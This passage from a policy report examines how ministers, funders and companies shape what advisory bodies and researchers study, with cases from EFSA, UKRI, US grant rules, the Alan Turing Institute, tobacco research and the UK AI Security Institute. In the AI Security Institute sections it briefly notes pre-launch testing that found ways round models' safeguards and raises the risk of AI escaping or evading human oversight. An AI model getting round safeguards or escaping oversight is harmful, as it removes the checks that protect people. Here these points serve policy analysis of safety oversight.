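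Both positions are defensible. The experts at a scoping meeting can judge whether enough research exists to write a chapter, but whether an accounting rule would encourage a risky technology is partly a political question. However, requiring consensus lets a few governments block a subject for any reason, including a commercial one, without saying why.

### A right to refuse the sponsor

The European Union founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis damaged public trust in official food advice. Its founding law, Regulation 178/2002, requires it to give a scientific opinion when the European Commission asks for one within its mission. The European Parliament and member states may also request opinions. In 2022, for example, the authority published one on dietary sugars that five Nordic countries had asked for. It may also issue opinions on its own initiative.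 A 2019 reform changed its board and tightened the rules on industry studies but left this power in place.

Unusually, the law also lets the authority refuse its sponsors' requests. It may refuse a request, or propose changes, if the request is unclear or repeats another one, but it must give reasons for refusing, so it can't quietly drop a question it finds awkward. It may also refuse to reopen a question on which it has already given an opinion if there is no new science to consider, which stops a sponsor from asking again and again until it gets an answer it prefers.

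When the European Food Safety Authority studies a question on its own initiative, it has to use staff who are also needed for other work. EU law requires it to assess many products, including pesticides and food additives, before companies may sell them, and much of this work has deadlines. Its management board must also keep the work programme consistent with the EU's food safety priorities. Own-initiative opinions have no deadline, so they are probably the easiest work to postpone in a busy year.

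### Refusal, delay and defunding

A sponsor who doesn't want an answer can refuse the question, delay the work or withdraw the funding. These methods leave different evidence and require different safeguards.

Refused questions are easiest to trace when people have to propose them in writing. In 2016 the climate panel had about thirty proposals for special reports and chose three, so anyone can compare those three with the rest. The Academies negotiate their statements of task before there is a contract, so if an agency official rules out a question in the first conversation, there may be no record that anyone raised it. A body with a legal right to start its own studies is fairly well protected against refusal, because it can study the question anyway.

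That right is less useful against delay, because a sponsor can stall a study without saying no. In December 2017 another part of the Interior Department suspended an Academies study on making offshore oil platforms safer. Its order allowed 90 days to restart the study or end the contract. According to a Washington Post article that ScienceAlert republished, officials had done neither six months later and were talking about a restart in September. The Academies warned that large changes to the study's scope might mean starting again with new committee members.

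The British drugs council has also had to wait for government responses. Under the 2011 protocol, ministers aim to answer its recommendations within three months. Johnson's letter of June 2025 mentioned the council's report on synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. In March 2026 Wood was still asking for the government's response, which the council wanted for another project. Wood acknowledged that the Home Office has to collect replies from several departments, which may fully explain the delay.

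Since 2024, governments on the climate panel have argued about when the next assessment should appear. Many want it in time for the UN's 2028 review of national climate efforts. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, want more time, partly so that researchers in developing countries can contribute more. This is a fair argument, but it would also suit a government that wanted the review to go ahead without the assessment. Delays nearly always come with an explanation like this. With a published deadline, outsiders can see when the work is late, though they still can't tell what motivated the delay.

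A sponsor can stop a single study or close a whole body by withdrawing its funding. The Interior Department ended the coal study while other grants continued. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, it also lost the office's help with questions its own committees might want answered. Closure is therefore a clumsy way to suppress one subject. A sponsor loses much less by threatening closure, and staff may respond by avoiding the subject.

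An advisory body is protected against defunding only if it has money that its sponsor can't withdraw. The Academies' endowments paid for one urgent review, but they could hardly replace all federal sponsorship. The drugs council has a stronger legal right to choose its questions but relies on the Home Office for its resources. A minister who wanted fewer self-commissioned studies could cut the council's support staff without changing its list.

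## Do ministers and funders change what researchers study?

Advisers mostly summarise existing research, so a sponsor can influence them earlier by choosing what scientists study. It can decide how much money each subject gets or pick the projects itself. Britain has a well-known rule about this, the Haldane principle, but the legal version covers only how projects are picked.

### What the Haldane principle protects

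The Haldane principle is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired the committee behind a 1918 report on the organisation of British government. People usually take it to mean that researchers, not politicians, should decide how to spend public research money. The historian David Edgerton argued in 2009 that this is an invented tradition. In his account, the 1918 report expected departments to run much of their own research, and politicians attached Haldane's name to the idea only in the 1960s. Ministers also openly departed from the principle after a 1971 report by Victor Rothschild, when they moved part of the research councils' money to departments, which then used it to commission applied research.

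Parliament first defined the Haldane principle in law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which also created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The original bill let ministers give UKRI directions. It didn't mention Haldane, as Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* pointed out at the time, and Parliament added the definition before passing the bill.

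That definition covers only "decisions on individual research proposals", which are best taken under it after an evaluation of the proposals' quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Ministers must "have regard" to this, so they have to consider it but may still decide otherwise. They can also divide UKRI's grant between the research councils, attach conditions to it, and issue directions that UKRI must obey. A minister who wanted more research on cyberattacks and less on discrimination could move the money without deciding on any individual proposal.

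The Act gives stronger protection to the block grants that universities in England receive through Research England, a part of UKRI. Ministers' conditions and directions on that money may not refer to particular programmes of research. Parliament could have protected the research councils in the same way, but an elected government would then have had little say over public research, even in an emergency.

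### How UKRI divides its money

In December 2025, UKRI stopped confirming an overall budget for each research council and began dividing its money by purpose, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* splits £38.6 billion over four years into four "buckets". Three follow the priorities that DSIT, then the government's science department, had set for its own research budget.

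| Bucket | 2026–27 (£ million) | 2029–30 (£ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
| Support for innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| Skills, facilities and other shared needs | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

Curiosity-driven research falls from 40% of the total to 36%. If inflation ran at 2% a year, its funding would buy about 6% less by 2029–30. Some of this is an accounting change, because UKRI will move some university funding into other budget categories from 2027. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) found it unclear how much of the change was a real cut rather than relabelling. UKRI warns against comparing the new figures with earlier budgets, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether ministers' priorities have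 displaced researchers' own.

Only £3.3 billion of the £14.5 billion in the curiosity-driven bucket pays for projects that researchers propose, while £8.9 billion goes to English universities as block grants. The annual budget for researchers' own proposals rises slightly, from £815 million to £866 million.

AI gains far more, as UKRI's budget for it as a government priority grows from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's computer science, will have less than that for researchers' own proposals in 2029–30, at £295 million. But UKRI gives a single figure for AI, without separating research on its dangers from research on making it more useful, so very little of the increase may go to studying its risks.

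In *One year of leading UKRI* (2026), UKRI's chief executive, Chapman, defends "matching the money to the mission" and argues that advancing knowledge, improving lives and driving growth support one another. Many researchers disagree with how UKRI has done this. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) describes "enormous blowback" on subjects as different as research culture and radio telescopes.

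### Political appointees and American grants

The US government has tried to give politicians more control over individual grants. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. They may take advice from peer reviewers but may not routinely defer to it. The order says, among other reasons, that the best proposals do not always win and that the government funds too much "unfocused research of marginal social utility".

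Messages from spring 2025 are good evidence that someone in the White House chose National Science Foundation grants to cut. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes the messages, written by Zachary Terrell, who worked at the foundation with the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE. In one, Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals the foundation funds. A spokesperson denied any contradiction and said Kratsios had been speaking for the White House science office. The public version of the messages hides the list, so nobody outside can check what the studies were about.

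In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule to carry out the executive order across government. Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* explains that senior appointees would have to approve funding proposals before agencies made awards. Agencies would also gain wider powers to end grants early. By July the proposal had drawn almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

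That month a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration can't use a change of policy to rewrite a grant's terms after awarding it and then cancel the grant on those new terms, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. The ruling protects researchers who already have grants, but a government could still write broader termination terms into new ones.

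Congress then passed a temporary spending law in September that bars OMB from finalising the rule, or a similar one, until 11 December 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by an American association of biologists, says that other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into their own policies. The National Science Foundation, however, removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. In mid-November Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

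The administration also considered a separate order for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has a medical research budget of more than $40 billion. Mogensen, in *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH*, described reports of a committee, including the OMB director, that could veto grants. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, urged the White House not to go ahead. A day later, a person familiar with the matter told Roll Call that the White House had dropped the plan. Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026), in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback*, thought a new version might still follow.

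Peer reviewers are unelected and spend other people's money, as supporters of these changes can fairly point out. But a government can already set priorities through budgets, which are public and which legislators can debate. A veto on a single proposal is much harder to see. The power to end grants early also gives researchers a reason to avoid any subject the next administration might dislike, even if the present one is willing to fund it.

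### The Alan Turing Institute turns to defence

Ministers can also press a whole institute to change its subject, as they did with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is a charity that depends heavily on public money and is separate from the UK institute that tests AI models. The government set up the Turing Institute in 2015, added AI to its remit in 2017, and gave it £100 million in 2024. Its research covered health, the environment and national security, and it had recently done more on responsible AI and ethics, including a report on how romance scammers use AI.

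The Turing was in trouble before ministers asked it to change direction. A 2024 UKRI review found that its governance and leadership needed to "evolve", and at the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in its leaders. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jean Innes, promised to concentrate on a few practical problems. In April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects.

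Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute in July. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and suggested changing its leadership to match. He said the institute should still receive the money it needed for its reforms, but that further government investment would depend on delivering this vision, and that ministers might review its longer-term funding the following year.

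Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding unless the Turing Institute did more defence research. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute agreed on 15 August to "step up" this work. According to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*, Kyle maintained that the institute was independent but had to give citizens value for money. Those positions are legally compatible but hard to reconcile in practice when the minister also defines what counts as value.

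Innes stepped down in September. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. The Guardian reported that the closures included work on online safety, housing and health inequality. The institute kept its centres for defence AI, AI in cyber defence, and emerging technology and security, and added a programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks.

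In 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but found that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice. UKRI asked for a new plan by September. On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers now saw "positive progress" on value for money.

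It is doubtful that Kyle's letter caused the removal of the 78 projects, although Computer Weekly attributes the removal to it. Girolami had announced a cut of about the same size three months before the letter. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) blames the institute's own failings, which would explain the cuts but not the turn to defence. Kyle's letter is the most likely reason for that turn, because it named defence and tied money to it. The institute may also have guessed in the spring what ministers would want, in which case they influenced its choices before Kyle wrote the letter.

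The Haldane principle did little to protect the Turing, because its legal definition covers decisions on individual proposals and Kyle asked for a change to a whole institute's mission. He wasn't necessarily wrong to ask. Britain may well have needed more defence research, and it's unreasonable to expect ministers to have no view about the purpose of a publicly funded national institute. Baroness Lloyd, a government member, told the Lords in November 2025 that the reforms would build on the institute's existing strengths, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). That may be true of its security research, but that research doesn't replace the closed projects.

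### A funder's chair takes a job at Anthropic

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has much more freedom from ministers than UKRI. Parliament set it up to fund ambitious research that may well fail, and ministers can direct it only on grounds of national security. It has a £59 million programme on mathematical methods for making AI safe. Its total annual budget will grow from £220 million to £400 million by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*.

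In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned this in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called the job a "global lobbying role" and saw "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI.

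Onwurah asked how the government had assessed the conflict before agreeing that Clifford could stay, and how it would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA collects. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, where a person steps out of the decisions concerned. She requested a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it.

The letter did not accuse Clifford of influencing a grant. ARIA's programme directors choose most of the projects, so recusal might deal with the few decisions that reach its board. But it would not stop staff from guessing which projects their chair's other employer would dislike. Recusal is also less practical when the conflict covers a large part of an agency's work, because a chair who leaves every discussion about AI can't do much of the job.

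### Moving researchers or choosing among them

These cases show sponsors trying to change the research agenda, but they don't show how far researchers change subject in response. A sponsor might persuade a health researcher to study cyberattacks, or it might pay people who already study them. If 15 of the Turing's 104 projects had been about defence, and all 15 had been among the 22 it kept, defence would have grown from 14% of its projects to 68% without any researcher changing subject.

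Getting researchers to change subjects is expensive, according to Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). Myers used data from the NIH, which funds researchers' own ideas but also calls for proposals on subjects it chooses. These calls differ in how much money they offer and how close they are to each scientist's earlier work. By comparing who applied for what, Myers estimated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar subject.

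Scientists were more likely to apply when a call resembled their previous research. Getting them to change direction even slightly took a lot of money, because scientists who change field have to learn new methods and lose some of the value of their old expertise. But Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost. The study measures responses to an offer, so it doesn't show how scientists respond when a funder closes their existing programme.

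A study of American stem cell research gives some evidence that they do. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared later research in this field with research on RNA interference, another recent breakthrough that the policy did not affect. For about two years, American output in stem cell research was 35% to 40% below the level they expected. It then recovered, helped by collaboration with scientists abroad. So the president did change what American scientists published, but for a shorter time than one might expect, partly because they could get money and materials elsewhere.

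### Patients, politicians and cautious applicants

People outside government can change research budgets too. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), Rachel Kahn Best tracked federal research spending on 53 diseases over 19 years. Diseases with more active advocacy groups gained money. Each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding the following year.

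This is a correlation, and a group might lobby harder when it sees that money is already coming. Best also found that as patient groups multiplied, politicians began to compare diseases by how much the government spent per death, and to treat patients as the intended beneficiaries of research money. Ideas about which patients deserved help came to matter more. One group's campaign could therefore change how Congress judged every other disease, including those nobody lobbied for. However, Best measured budgets, and a larger budget for a disease might go to scientists who already studied it.

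Political attention can also drive researchers away from a subject even when they lose no funding. In 2003 critics in Congress questioned NIH grants for research on sex and drug use, and the House of Representatives came within two votes of blocking several of them. Meanwhile, a conservative campaign group had compiled a list of more than 150 researchers. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Joanna Kempner surveyed 82 of the researchers involved in the dispute and interviewed 30.

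About half of the researchers surveyed said they now removed controversial words from their grant applications. About a quarter said they had dropped whole topics, and four had changed jobs. Removing words might be harmless, since a scientist can describe the same study in blander language. But the researchers who dropped topics did so because they expected further trouble, even though the attempt to block the grants had failed. The survey relied on researchers' own reports and had no comparison group, and those most upset by the affair may have been the most likely to respond.

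### What tobacco companies paid for

Companies that fund research have the same two options as governments. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, by Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018), reviews 36 studies of how companies use these options. Nineteen compared the subjects of industry-funded research with those of other research, and generally found that companies favoured products and activities they could sell. The other 17 drew on companies' internal documents and described strategies to reshape whole fields around subjects that would help the companies in court or in politics.

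The comparisons can't show whether funders change what researchers study or pick researchers who already study what interests them. A drug company will naturally fund people who study drugs, and those people may have chosen their subject long before they met the company. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but they come mostly from industries that ended up in court, so they probably show worse behaviour than usual.

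Tobacco is the best-documented example. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette companies founded a research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of scientists chose most of its grants, and much of the work was respectable. But a lot of it concerned genetics, viruses and the general biology of disease, which helped the companies argue that the causes of cancer were still unsettled. Company lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects", some of them with lawsuits in mind.

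Scientists did not have to share the tobacco companies' opinions to get their funding. When Michael Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists funded in 1989 by the companies' Council for Tobacco Research, the vast majority said what the companies publicly denied, that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases.

The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, founded in 1988, also had two ways of choosing projects. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1996) found that most of the projects approved by its peer reviewers didn't study second-hand smoke. Most of the projects that tobacco company executives approved directly did study it, and Barnes and Bero suspected that the companies wanted them as evidence for their own position. Peer review probably improved the quality of the first group, but it could not make the center fund more research on second-hand smoke. The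 companies agreed in a 1998 legal settlement with American states to close both organisations.

### Would AI researchers respond in the same way?

Kempner's results probably apply fairly directly to AI, because they depend on researchers' fear of losing money or reputation, which isn't specific to one science. Similarly, now that the National Science Foundation has cancelled misinformation grants, a researcher who wants to study how chatbots spread falsehoods has a good reason to rename the project or choose another subject.

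Myers's results need more adjustment before they can be applied to AI. Medical researchers may depend on laboratories, patients or animals that suit one subject, while an AI tester can often study a different danger with the same software and computers. A sponsor might move a tester from cyberattacks to deception cheaply, but turning a machine-learning engineer into an expert on employment would cost much more. Many AI risk bodies are also so new that their sponsors hardly need to move anyone between subjects. The sponsors can hire specialists in the risks they care about, and all the staff may then feel free to study what they like.

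Patient lobbying is a weaker guide to AI funding, because people with a disease usually know they have it and can find one another, while a job applicant may never learn that an AI tool marked them down. If organised groups win research money in AI as they did in medicine, research on harms that people can't easily recognise is likely to get less of it.

The stem cell study may also make AI research look more resilient than it is. Scientists abroad could keep working with stem cells when American funding became scarce, but outsiders can't fully examine a private AI model without its developer's help. Another country's institute could replace a lost government grant more easily than lost access to a model.

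Tobacco is the least exact comparison, because cigarette companies mostly wanted scientists to study other causes of disease, while AI companies fund a good deal of research into the dangers of their own products. In both cases, though, peer review can't correct a funder's choice of subject.

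## Who decides what the UK's AI Security Institute studies?

Ministers set the limits of the UK institute's work and can change them without asking Parliament. The institute is a team inside a government department. It has no founding law like the one that lets Britain's drugs council choose its own subjects. Its remit is instead spread across speeches, policy papers, press releases and letters, and ministers have reworded it several times since 2023. The institute's staff appear to have a good deal of freedom within these limits, and they sometimes influence ministers.

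### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute as building directly on the taskforce. Ministers wanted the taskforce to make foundation models safe, but also to help Britain build and use them. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it was working mainly on safety.

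AI companies may have contributed to that shift. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak remembered them warning that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with serious consequences for government, jobs and national security. The meeting could help explain why a body with industrial aims began testing for danger, but not why the body was created, because it took place in May, after ministers had announced the taskforce.

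When Sunak announced the institute that autumn, he promised it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* later quoted this promise against his successors. The founding paper, which the government presented to Parliament in November 2023, set four priorities for evaluations: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Under effects on society, it listed biased outputs, discrimination, and harm to privacy and democracy. It also ruled out making the institute a regulator.

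The institute's plans of February 2024 kept all these areas but were most specific about misuse, where it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. One of its early case studies did look at bias, examining whether a language model gave different career advice to people of different sexes and social classes. But the results it published that May from tests of five models covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act as an agent, and how easily users could get round safeguards, but not bias. So the institute was already spending much of its effort on security, although its written remit was still broader.

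### What ministers claimed in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the Labour government's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Within ten days his department had explained the change in a UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*; a written statement to Parliament; and a letter from Kyle (2025) to the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah.

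| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Written statement, 24 February | Letter, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work changing? | It "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The new name "better reflects" the priorities the team always had | The change meets "public expectations" |
| Bias and free speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | Its work "doesn't centre on" them | The institute "will not focus" on them |
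| Who deals with bias instead? | No one named | A grant competition and the department's work on AI assurance | The same two |
| AI that escapes human control | Not mentioned | A possibility that ministers "cannot afford to ignore" | The same |

Kyle put his name to two documents on the same day. One used the phrase "will not focus", which expresses a decision, and the other used "doesn't centre on", which describes how things already are. An MP who read both could not have told whether he had removed bias from the remit or thought it had never been there.

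The promise that the work "won't change" was largely accurate for weapons and cyberattacks, which the institute had tested for since its first year. But the same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also excluded a subject that the founding paper had included.

Kyle's claim that the institute had always had these priorities was stronger than his critics allowed. Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, agreed that the focus had been on security "from the start", and the test results of May 2024 support this. But "always" is too strong, given Sunak's promise, the founding paper and the case study on career advice. Kyle was mostly describing where the effort had already gone, and then he turned that description into a limit. In 2024, a researcher who wanted to test models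 for discrimination could cite the founding paper in support. A year later, the same researcher would have had to argue against the minister, and might well not have tried.

Free speech is the oddest item on the list, because neither Sunak's promise nor the founding paper had assigned it to the institute. The new American administration, however, cared about it. Three days before Kyle spoke, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had used a speech at a summit in Paris to object to censorship and ideological bias in AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that ministers had Washington in mind. In his letter, Kyle gave another reason, that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months.

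### The objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had previously committed to dealing with a range of harms through the AI Security Institute but was now leaving them unaddressed, and he could not see who would take them on. He added that scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain showed how inaction could turn the public against AI.

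Andrew Dudfield, who leads AI work at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that if government paid less attention to the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

The OECD entry, by contrast, describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. This is hard to reconcile with the press release, although the new criminal misuse team did add to the institute's work.

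Birtwistle's first complaint is right about the promise, but his second depends on how good the alternatives were, and Kyle named two. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce bias in AI systems, opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, less than half of one per cent of the taskforce's initial funding. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as claimed and can be trusted. That work mostly encouraged businesses to buy and sell such checks. Both are useful, but neither had a government team test unreleased models for discrimination.

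There is still a decent argument for dividing the work this way. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and Britain's existing equality and data protection regulators may be better placed to judge a tool in use than a laboratory that sees only the underlying model. An institute that tried to cover everything might also do its work on weapons badly.

But this argument holds only if someone else covers the issues the institute leaves out. Kyle had said that "my department addresses these issues". In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office, misinformation and online safety went to the culture department, while AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office itself. The government's fact sheet on the changes did not assign AI bias or AI assurance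 to anyone by name, though officials may have carried on with the work under a new minister.

The ban on studying bias was also narrower than some critics feared. The AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda covered cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems. It also covered how AI can influence people and how resilient society is as more people depend on it, which are subjects close to the misinformation and social harms in Sunak's promise. Bias, which Kyle had named, was not among the main headings.

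### A sponsor next door to the prime minister

The Cabinet Office has sponsored the institute since the break-up. The institute is part of the Cabinet Office's new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Burnham did not need a vote in Parliament to move it. The taskforce had direct access to the prime minister in 2023, and three years later, after a period in an ordinary department, the institute is back in much the same position.

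The AI Taskforce is based there too, but ministers want it to promote growth and get the public sector using AI. It answers to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports to Burnham. The government published these reporting lines but not the institute's. The old department also tried both to spread AI and to study its risks, so the worry that a sponsor keen to spread AI will not want bad news about it isn't new.

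The move may particularly affect the institute's work on cyberattacks, one of its main subjects. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the move separated the government's AI security work from its cyber policy for the first time, because cyber policy went to the culture department. One Secretary of State used to oversee both, but the institute's staff now have to coordinate with another department's ministers.

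Most of the institute's leaders have come from the centre of government or moved between the two. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build the institute's programme of work. Burnham and Narayan praised her in the announcement, which did not state who had chosen her as vice-chair or who appoints the chair and the directors. In 2023, at least, ministers picked the taskforce's chair.

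This closeness could help the institute as much as limit it. Someone who has worked for a prime minister knows how to get a prime minister's attention, but will also have a good idea of which projects would cause trouble in Downing Street and can drop them before anybody objects.

### Instructions, new tasks and money

Ministers also intervene directly in the institute's work. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, whether or not their developers publish them openly. He also said he had launched the criminal misuse team.

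The institute was given more tasks on 12 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) assigned it to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gave it a significant role in shaping technical standards. All these additions concern security or control. It's quite possible that the institute's own scientists suggested some of them, since ministers usually announce officials' good ideas as the government's.

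These records show ministers adding work one piece at a time, but not how, or whether, a minister approves the whole programme. The drugs council's protocol sets out much more clearly who proposes what. The institute's researchers may have just as much freedom in practice as the council, but outsiders have no similar document to check this against, and the researchers have none to cite if a minister objects to a project.

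The institute's money is hard to follow as well. In the 2023 founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly sum for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed that much. This was a fairly long commitment for a new public body, but a government can revise it at any spending review. The latest increase is part of a £500 million package in the 2026 Budget, which the Prime Minister's Office described as coming on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. It did not state how much of either sum would go to the institute, so a minister could shift money from testing models to defending hospitals' computers without changing either total.

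### The promise of a legal footing

Kyle once intended to give the institute more independence. In November 2024 he told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation with some separation from ministers. The bill would also make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding.

The following July an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied without mentioning the institute. She said the government believed existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

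Pressure for a law has grown since then. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 about two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. A peer said the institute had found ways round their safeguards before launch, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer added that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

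In the September letter about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, which the UK Parliament published, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That month an MP, Alex Sobel, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers rejected the ban but were "exploring" narrower national security measures. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

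Ministers have since sounded more willing to legislate. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider whether a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could help protect essential services from AI that evades human oversight. Neither that announcement nor Burnham's measures of 30 November included the arm's-length body that Kyle had promised two years earlier.

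Most of this argument has been about the institute's power over companies. More power would help, because the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. But a law that let the institute delay a launch would not stop a minister from telling it to ignore discrimination. Only the other half of Kyle's promise, some legal separation from ministers, would do much to prevent that, and far fewer people have been asking for it.

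Ministers may have good reasons for keeping the institute within government and its remit out of law. A remit written into law in 2023 might have looked dated by 2026, when ministers wanted quick work on AI agents. An institute at arm's length might also find it harder to reach the prime minister. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an April answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, and a body with that job needs ministers to listen. Even the drugs council's legal right to choose its subjects has never obliged ministers to take its advice.

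### A committee waits for a meeting

Members of Parliament have less influence over the institute than ministers do, as the Commons Business and Trade Committee discovered in 2026 while investigating what AI will do to businesses and jobs. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records its final panel on 8 July, when three ministers, including Narayan, gave evidence. The committee also asked to meet the institute that month.

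On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete to complain that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). When the institute replied, it proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called the meeting "central" to the evidence the inquiry still needed and objected that a public institution should not treat Parliament this way. He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent Narayan a copy.

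There may be ordinary explanations for this. The request arrived just before a change of prime minister and the abolition of the institute's department, so officials may have been unsure who could approve a meeting. August is also a slow month. Nothing in Byrne's letter suggests that the institute was hiding findings or that a minister had told it to stay away.

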